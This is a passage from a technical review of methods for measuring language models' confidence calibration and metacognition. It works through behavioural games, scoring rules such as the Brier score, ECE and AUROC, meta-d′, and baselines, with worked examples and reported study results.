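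The game still has an advantage over a direct question. In Ackerman's tests, the models' stated confidence followed surface signs of difficulty more closely than their choices in the game did.

### The Second Chance Game

In the second game, the model sees a question from the first test again, without its earlier answer. The prompt says that the earlier answer was wrong, even if it was right, and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered.

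Some answers change only because the prompt is different, so as a control, Ackerman told the model that its earlier response was "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. A model that changed 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game would score 0.375, because its rate rose by 30 of a possible 80 percentage points.

At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Ackerman also checked whether they could have done this without predicting their answers, by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming less consistent in general. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. The models that did well did not always do well at delegating. Predicting an answer therefore seems to be a different ability from judging whether it is right, and a benchmark of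 confidence needs only the Delegate Game.

### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* has 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model answers a question, then decides whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it is right. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points. A model that keeps or withdraws every answer scores zero.

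Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average of the 20 models tested, at 39.4 points. Five models, four of them from Google, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right.

In places, the ranking depends on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 points on the 88 questions about executive functions, such as switching between tasks. It got 97.7% of them right and withdrew both of its wrong answers. If it had kept one of the two, its average over the five areas would have fallen by ten points, moving it from first place to fourth.

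In the sixth area, the model first chooses whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 98.6% of these questions, which the paper interprets as a failure to regulate its own behaviour. But a hint can raise the expected score only if the chance of success without one is below 50%, and Sonnet's average score in this area was 0.91, so answering almost everything directly was a sensible policy.

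### Whether self-knowledge changes decisions

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models with five measures of confidence. A model could bet points on its answer, decline to answer, choose between an easier and a harder question, or hand the question to a tool or a person. The fifth measure was hedging language in a free reply. Each measure used the same underlying question in a new conversation, so question difficulty could not explain differences between the measures.

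The bets are hard to interpret as probabilities. A model bets 1 to 10 points, which it gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, a bet of 10 gains two points on average and a bet of 5 gains one. A model that follows this incentive perfectly would bet 10 whenever its confidence is above 50%, whether it is 55% or 99%, and 1 whenever it is below.

Wang also reports a positive "MIRROR gap" for every model and takes it as a sign of overconfidence. But the gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely, so it can't be negative, and it doesn't take the size of the bets into account. Llama 3.3 70B was right 77% of the time when betting and 50% when answering freely, which suggests that the format changed either the answers or how they were marked.

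The test of decisions does not depend on the bets. Wang used each model's earlier results to find its weak subjects, then gave it two-part tasks whose parts required different skills. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak subjects that the model attempted without help and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| No information about its own abilities | 60.0% |
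| Its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores, with an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside software decides when to hand over a part | 14.3% |

Giving the models their own scores made no measurable difference, but telling them to use the scores helped somewhat. The drop in the last row is weak evidence about self-assessment, because the software made the decision for the model, and a part that the model never attempts can't count as a confident failure. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary. Overall success still rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the help was right only about half the time.

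### Stating the cost of a mistake

Most of these tests don't specify how cautious the model should be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an instruction to each question to answer only if confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly prints 2.) If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is zero when *p* is 0.75. With an 80% chance of being right, answering gains 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With a 60% chance, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. The same calculation gives a penalty of 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold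 of 0.9.

A tester can repeat the questions at several thresholds and see how accuracy and errors change, without the model having to state a probability. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for answering exactly when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a version of the rule that awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. The break-even point is the same. In an earlier trial by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would all have scored better by never answering.

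Moon's main test used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often, the opposite of what the rule requires. A tester who used only one threshold could easily have mistaken the effect of the wording for obedience to the rule.

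The count of abstentions also depends on how people choose to detect them. For one reasoning model, Moon's model grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions, while searching the first sentence for an abstention phrase gave 1%.

A model sometimes follows an instruction in one wording but not in another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find one that worked. Searching for an effective wording is reasonable when studying what a model can do, but in a benchmark it would favour whichever model had the most effort put into its prompts.

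### Separating confidence from attitude to risk

Choices reflect a system's risk tolerance as well as its confidence. Two models could both be 80% sure of an answer, and the more cautious one might withdraw it. DeepSeek R1 may have withdrawn its correct answers for this reason. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, an early report on Ackerman's games, similarly notes that a model that delegates too often may simply have a high threshold for answering.

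One remedy is to compare a model's choices on its right and wrong answers, as the keep-or-withdraw score does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* provides some evidence that this works. Removing cautious wording from a prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on a set of factual questions from 72% to 35%. In all eight cases the paper examined, though, models abstained more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. The comparison fails for a model that keeps every answer, because nobody can tell from its choices which answers it doubts.

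The tester can also supply the probability, so that the model only has to decide. Moon showed the small models their own answers, stated the chance that each was right and gave the threshold rule. The models still hardly responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a measure where strict rule-following scores 1. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain that result, although some of the models partly relied on their own estimates instead of the supplied figure. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) removed the question and left only a gamble. Models chose more rationally in the gamble than when they also had to answer a question and estimate their confidence, so part of their difficulty was in combining the steps.

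A third design records both the system's reported belief and its choice, then estimates how the belief leads to the choice. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) did this for six models on three tasks and found that five of them kept nearly the same order, from most to least cautious, across the tasks. A benchmark could use such an estimate to distinguish a cautious model from an unsure one, although any bias in the reported beliefs would also bias the estimate.

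*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) shows why it helps to have both a model's stated confidence and its choices. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, since a penalty does not change the chance of being right. But they kept answering hard questions when abstaining would have scored better, so their choices alone would have made them seem surer of their answers than they said they were.

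## Scoring the reports against the outcomes

After the test, the tester has a probability (the system's stated confidence) and an outcome (right or wrong) for each answer. A score condenses these into one number, but different scores can rank the same systems in opposite orders. In the invented test of 100 questions from the first section, the system gave 90% confidence on 60 answers, of which 48 were right, and 60% confidence on the other 40, of which 20 were right.

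### Three scores for the same answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group and weights it by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*, *a*ₖ is the share of those that are right, and *c*ₖ is their average confidence. In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.10. Both groups are overconfident, so subtracting overall accuracy (68%) from average confidence (78%) gives the same figure. Grouping changes the result only when some groups are overconfident and others underconfident.

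The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, needs no groups:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.6, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.206. The 12 wrong answers at 90% contribute nearly half of the total.

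AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(right > wrong) + ½ × P(right = wrong)

Pairing each of the 68 right answers with each of the 32 wrong ones gives 2,176 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 48 × 20 = 960 of them, and the two tie in 48 × 12 + 20 × 20 = 976. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (960 + 488) / 2,176 = 0.665. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so the AUROC would be the same if the system had reported 2% and 1% instead of 90% and 60%.

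On real data, a system can do badly on some of these scores and well on others. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, better than that of the invented system. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

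### The parts of the Brier score

Murphy's decomposition, which comes from meteorology, splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. It is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.010.

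Resolution rewards a system for dividing its answers into groups with different accuracy. It is the weighted average of the squared differences between each group's accuracy and the base rate of 68%. In the example, it is 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.68)² + 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.68)² = 0.0216.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is largest when exactly half the answers are right. Here it is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. Together the parts give 0.010 − 0.0216 + 0.2176 = 0.206, the score calculated above.

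If the system had instead reported an uninformative 68% confidence for every answer, all the answers would be in one group with no gap between confidence and accuracy. Its ECE would be 0, and its Brier score would be the uncertainty term alone, 0.2176.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as in the example | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.665 |
| 68% on every answer | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.5 |
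| 80% and 50%, for the same two groups | 0 | 0.196 | 0.665 |

Always reporting 68% gives a better ECE than the original system but a worse Brier score. In the last row, correcting the two numbers without changing which answers get the higher one improves the Brier score by 0.010, exactly the reliability term.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that because this kind of correction is easy, testers should compare systems with scores like the Brier score and use calibration measures only during development, to check whether the numbers need correcting. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, want calibration measures to become standard in benchmark reports, although they consider ECE and similar measures increasingly inadequate for systems that act as agents.

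Ferrer and Ramos are right that calibration alone can't show which system is more useful. But their claim that reporting it has no practical role when nobody can change the system seems too strong. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right about 80% of the time when it says "90%" can allow for the difference. Publishing the Brier score together with its parts would help people both compare systems and make that adjustment. According to Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, every strictly proper score can be split in the same way.

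### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

A scoring rule is proper if a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the system states *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating either 60% or 100% gives 0.20.

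Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential because using the plain difference would reward exaggeration. The same system's expected penalty would then be 0.32 for honestly stating 80% but only 0.20 for claiming 100%.

ECE has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reward detailed reports. A system that is right on 80% of one kind of question and 50% of another could get an ECE of zero by reporting those figures, but, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, it could do equally well by reporting its overall accuracy every time. In a short test, the constant answer is even safer, because chance creates a gap between confidence and accuracy in every group of answers, and honest, detailed reports create more groups.

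Ferrer and Ramos explain proper scores in terms of decisions. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is above a threshold *t*. The penalty is *t* for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − *t* for rejecting a right one. The Brier score is twice the average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with every threshold weighted equally. This weighting may not suit a hospital that acts only on answers with at least 95% confidence.

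The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported 100% on most of Dai and Wang's questions and was often wrong, would have had an infinitely bad score. A tester can cap the penalty, but the ranking may then depend on the cap chosen.

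### Groups and small samples

If a system uses only a few confidence values, the tester can treat each value as a group. Otherwise someone has to choose the boundaries between groups. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applies five grouping rules to the same confidence values from a model that chooses from fixed options. The average ECE ranged from 0.133 with five groups to 0.156 with 20. Two corrected versions of the confidence values had lower ECE under every rule and ranked in the same order, so a comparison can hold even when the individual figures depend on the grouping rule.

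The number of groups can matter more in a small sample. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, studied forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, from a single season. They drew reliability diagrams, which plot how often an event happened against its stated probability. The diagrams looked drastically different when they divided the same forecasts into 9, 10 and 11 groups.

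Wide groups can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a group have 82% confidence and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 88% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the group adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence differs from accuracy by ten points in each half.

If the groups are narrow, each has too few answers to estimate its accuracy well. Even 60 answers give only a rough estimate. With 48 right out of 60, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. For the 40 answers at 60% confidence, the standard error is about 8 points, so chance could easily explain the whole ten-point gap.

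Chance also pushes ECE upwards, because a group adds to the score whether its accuracy is too high or too low. A perfectly calibrated system that gave ten answers at each of ten confidence levels (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average, the same as the overconfident system in the example.

AUROC doesn't require sorting answers into groups, but it needs enough right and wrong answers to be reliable. In the study of open conjectures, counting 11 solutions among 92 conjectures gave an AUROC of 0.660. A stricter count of nine raised it to 0.718, while the ECE moved only from 0.495 to 0.517. A human decision about a couple of proofs therefore visibly changed how well the model seemed to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

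Putting the same number of answers in each group avoids nearly empty groups. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with 11 groups for 1,000 questions. The method works less well for a model that gives the same round number on most questions, because identical reports belong in the same group.

Dimitriadis and colleagues set the groups automatically. Their method starts with a separate group for each confidence value. Whenever a group has lower accuracy than the group below it in confidence, the method merges the two, until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated system's results might fall from it by chance. Because the method assumes that higher confidence never means lower accuracy, it would hide a real drop in accuracy at higher confidence.

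### Mixed subjects and unequal accuracy

Pooling questions from different subjects can hide poor calibration. Suppose a system answers equal numbers of history and law questions, gives 70% confidence on every one, and is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the law questions. Its overall ECE is zero, but its confidence is 20 points too low in history and 20 points too high in law.

Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. If the same system gave 90% confidence on every history question and 50% on every law question, its overall AUROC would be 0.74. Within each subject it would be 0.5, because the system's confidence would reflect which subject was harder for it but not which answers were wrong. A lawyer using it only for law would get no help from its confidence.

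ECE is also hard to compare between systems with different accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02, even though its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong.

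The Brier score also depends on accuracy, as ConfidenceBench illustrates. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and stating 70.5% throughout would have given a worse score, about 0.208. The volunteer actually scored 0.105 because the stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

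### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists have tried to separate knowing an answer from knowing that one knows it. They usually apply signal detection theory to tasks with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. In this theory, each sentence produces an internal signal, which is higher on average for positive sentences. The answer depends on which side of a cutoff the signal falls, and confidence depends on how far it falls from the cutoff.

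Ability on the task, called *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average signals for the two kinds of sentence, in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the system calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative ones that it calls positive. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give *z* values of about 1 and −1, so *d′*, the difference between them, is about 2.

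AUROC tends to rise with *d′* even if a system's self-assessment does not improve. In the simplest version of the theory, an ideal observer with a *d′* of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a *d′* of 2, it is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both observers use all the information they have, but the second one's mistakes lie closer to the cutoff, where confidence is low.

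Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the system's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-*d′* divided by *d′*. A system with a *d′* of 2 and a meta-*d′* of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, so its confidence ratings reflect only part of the information available from the task. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio above 1 means the ratings reflect information that did not go into the answer. This could happen if a model detected a mistake just after answering.

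Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three such tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some information.

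Across the tasks, AUROC closely followed *d′*, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks, but the M-ratio did not differ significantly. In one comparison, the two measures gave opposite results. Mistral had the higher M-ratio on speech and writing, but DeepSeek had the higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences, where its *d′* was larger. Someone who looked only at AUROC would have concluded that DeepSeek was better at self-assessment, when it mainly had an easier task.

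*Measuring metacognitive performance* reports that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task ability and varies considerably when people repeat a test of the usual length. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials for each model and task, but most benchmarks have far fewer questions. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) nevertheless found no alternative that clearly outperformed the M-ratio.

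Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, use the difference between the two kinds of ability instead of their ratio. Their measure varied far less across eight datasets than ECE, AUROC or the Brier score, and they take this as evidence that it is independent of task ability. But a measure could also be stable because it responds to very little, and Rahnev found that the difference measures he tested depended strongly on task performance.

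### When a question has more than two answers

Most questions put to language models are not choices between two answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 8,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven randomness settings, for 224,000 trials in total. The study measured confidence as the average log probability of an answer's tokens, so the results describe an internal signal rather than the confidence a model would report to a user.

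An earlier version of the paper used the M-ratio, but Cacioli withdrew those results. Calculating *d′* requires a two-way decision, and a factual question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" does not involve one. The analysis had used right and wrong answers in place of the two kinds of stimulus, so *d′* and meta-*d′* came from the same table of correctness and confidence, and their ratio was bound to be near 1. Dai and Wang's efficiency scores for different confidence scales are open to the same objection wherever their questions had more than two possible answers.

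The replacement measure is the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

*I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

*H* is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, and *I* is how much knowing the confidence reduces it. In the running example, uncertainty falls from 0.904 to 0.833 bits, a drop of about 8%. The measure works with any number of possible answers.

| Model | Right | Uncertainty removed | AUROC |
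|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 30.0% | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 26.3% | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 20.6% | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 15.1% | 0.760 |

These figures are for trivia questions at one setting. The differences affect how much accuracy improves when low-confidence answers are discarded. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26.3 points for Llama-3-8B-Base but by only 17.4 for Gemma. All four models' confidence was least informative in science and technology. However, the new measure put the models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions, so it has yet to prove more useful for ranking them.

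The paper also withdrew a more striking result from its second version, that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. The software that marked the answers often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the software had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better marking, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its rank for informativeness fell from first to third. The link between lower accuracy and more informative confidence weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on the others. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the new software rejected were correct, so small differences between the models are still doubtful.

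### The calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports each model's calibration error beside its accuracy. The models gave each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%, and a model grader marked the answers. The calibration error is a root mean square, which squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. It gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 20 points, the ECE is 10 points but the root-mean-square error is about 14.

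In the results from early 2025, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 13.4% correctly and had an error of 80%. When almost every answer is wrong, the calibration error is close to the average stated confidence. GPT-4o could have cut its error to 2.7% by stating 0% confidence on every question.

Phan and colleagues described the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, meaning confident false answers. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could be wrong on every question and still have a calibration error of zero if it always stated 0% confidence. Anyone who read its confidence would know not to trust its answers, but the model would be useless for answering questions. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have an error of 100% without ever hallucinating.

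Switching to the Brier score doesn't solve this problem, because the model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score there too. A proper scoring rule rewards reporting an honest probability for a given answer, but it doesn't reward choosing a good answer. A system that has a 60% chance of being right, and reports 60%, has an expected Brier score of 0.24. It could reduce that to 0 by deliberately giving a false answer with 0% confidence.

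A tester can remove this incentive by awarding one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. An honest system's expected score is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. Reporting accuracy beside the Brier score also exposes the trick.

The exam used only questions that leading models had failed, which can also exaggerate the models' overconfidence. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to produce about 13,000 such questions, and the final questions came from those. The calibration errors therefore don't show how overconfident the models would be on an ordinary set of expert questions.

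As accuracy rises, it becomes harder to get a low calibration error by always stating 0% confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, the refined version, so always stating 0% would give it an error of 68 points. But always stating 68% would reduce the error to zero, so a low calibration error still would not show that a model could identify its own mistakes.

### What to report together

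A useful report on the 100-question example would start with the numbers of right and wrong answers, 68 and 32, then give the Brier score of 0.206 with its three parts and the AUROC of 0.665. If it included ECE, it would state how the tester grouped the answers and how many were in each group. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports ECE and the Brier score together because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and adds a measure of how much of the confidence range a model uses.

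The share of errors made with high confidence is also easy to understand. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) sets the cutoff for high confidence at 90%. In the example, 12 of the 32 wrong answers had 90% confidence, so someone who checked only the less confident answers would miss 37.5% of the errors.

Every figure needs a margin of error, and a benchmark that covers several subjects needs separate results for each subject. The M-ratio is worth adding for two-way tasks with thousands of trials. The tester should also publish the original answer, the stated confidence and the mark for each question. Cacioli could correct the results because all 224,000 of the models' answers were still on file and could be marked again with the new software.

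## Baselines that a self-assessment has to beat

A system's confidence may be of little use even if it separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, because a user might separate them equally well by the length of each question. The table lists the main baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What a system shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| The same probability for every answer | Its confidence varies in a useful way |
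| Surface features of the question, such as length and topic | Its confidence reflects more than how hard the question looks |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Its confidence adds something to asking again |
| Another model's confidence | It has information that the other model lacks |
| A predictor trained on its past results | Its confidence adds something to its record |

The order varies between tests, so a tester should calculate several of these.

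### Constant forecasts and surface features

In the 100-question example, the system's Brier score of 0.206 is only about 5% better than the 0.2176 it would get by always stating 68%. Strictly, the constant percentage should come from earlier questions of the same kind, since nobody knows a test's base rate in advance.

Even a baseline that always predicts success can be hard to beat on accuracy. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked about as well.

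Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared models' confidence with several other predictors. They asked a model 20 times whether it could answer a question and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. One of the other predictors was a simple statistical one that used 19 features of the question's text, such as its length and reading difficulty. Another was the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models tested. The figures are AUROCs.

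| Questions | Model | Own confidence | Question features | All models' average | Question and reasoning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts (LegalBench) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Scientific code (SciCode) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
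| Olympiad maths (Omni-MATH) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

On legal contracts, Gemini's confidence was slightly worse than chance at predicting whether its answers were correct, while a statistical predictor based on the question's surface features was moderately useful. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the predictor had learned from Gemini's marked answers to other legal questions and Gemini had received no such feedback.

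For the last column, the predictor also used features of the reasoning that the model wrote before answering yes or no, such as how often it used words like "maybe". This predictor beat the model's own confidence in four of the seven rows. The reasoning apparently contained signs of difficulty that the final judgement did not reflect.

### Repeated answers and other models

Agreement among repeated answers needs neither training nor a second model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with stated confidence in two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. Three further answers allow only four levels of agreement, which limits how finely the method can rank. The exact figures are uncertain because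 the models made only nine and eight errors after the researchers corrected the answer key. For four of the nine errors and two of the eight, all three further answers repeated the mistake, so agreement could not flag them.

Another model's confidence is often a tougher baseline. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge their own answers and each other's. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, the two models were about equally good at predicting whether each would succeed. A tester who uses a second model as a baseline should therefore choose one of similar ability or hide the answers from it, because otherwise the comparison mostly measures which model knows the subject better.

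The strongest baseline in the study was a predictor trained on past results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models, including the much larger Llama 3 70B. On MMLU, the predictor's AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama 3 70B's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if its answer was correct. The predictor also worked for models outside its training data, but less well for new sets of questions. It needed marks for about 5% of a new set to become well calibrated on that set. Its main drawback is the amount of marking required, because the training used close to 10,000 marked answers from each model.

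### Twenty models and six benchmarks

In their main experiment, Moran and Whiting tested 20 models from seven developers on the six benchmarks in the table, using 421 to 1,000 questions from each. Before a model tried a question, they asked it to say, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without some piece of help. For SQuAD the missing help was the passage containing the answer, and for MMLU-Pro it was the list of options.

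On the factual questions, the models broadly agreed about which questions were hard, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. When two models disagreed, the one that answered yes was almost always the one that answered yes more often overall.

To look for self-knowledge beyond this shared scale, the researchers measured pairwise calibration, which tests whether the more confident of two models does better on a question. They computed the rank correlation between the two models' differences in confidence and their differences in success across all the questions. A correlation of 1 means the more confident model reliably does better, and 0 means the difference in confidence carries no information. The average over all pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, which is tiny but more than chance would produce.

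Even a high value would not prove that the models knew their own particular strengths. Suppose a strong model and a weak one agree that 30 questions are easy, 30 are moderate and 30 are hard. The strong model predicts that it will answer the easy and moderate questions correctly, the weak one predicts this only for the easy questions, and both are right. The more confident model then does better on every moderate question, but each model needed only a shared sense of difficulty and a rough idea of its overall level to make its predictions.

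Moran and Whiting therefore compared models with similar overall accuracy, and the small positive correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. This suggests that the models share some ability to predict which questions are hard for language models in general, but have little ability to predict where they differ from one another. The test could have missed a weak signal, since each model gave only one yes or no per question and few pairs of models were closely matched.

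### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, the average correlation was 0.072, and it did not shrink when the researchers compared equally accurate models. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning, where the median correlation was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had that training showed no significant effect.

The reasoning models had often solved the problem while considering whether they could, then reported the result. Moran and Whiting identified these replies with a rule based on signs such as equations and numbered steps. They had no labelled examples to check the rule against, so they inspected samples of its decisions until the division seemed reasonable. Their explanation depends partly on that judgement, although the difference between the two groups of models was large.

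They treat the exception as a confound because they wanted to measure whether a model can judge its ability without using that ability. That makes sense for a test of forecasting, but the confound matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer.

### Whether useful confidence has to be private

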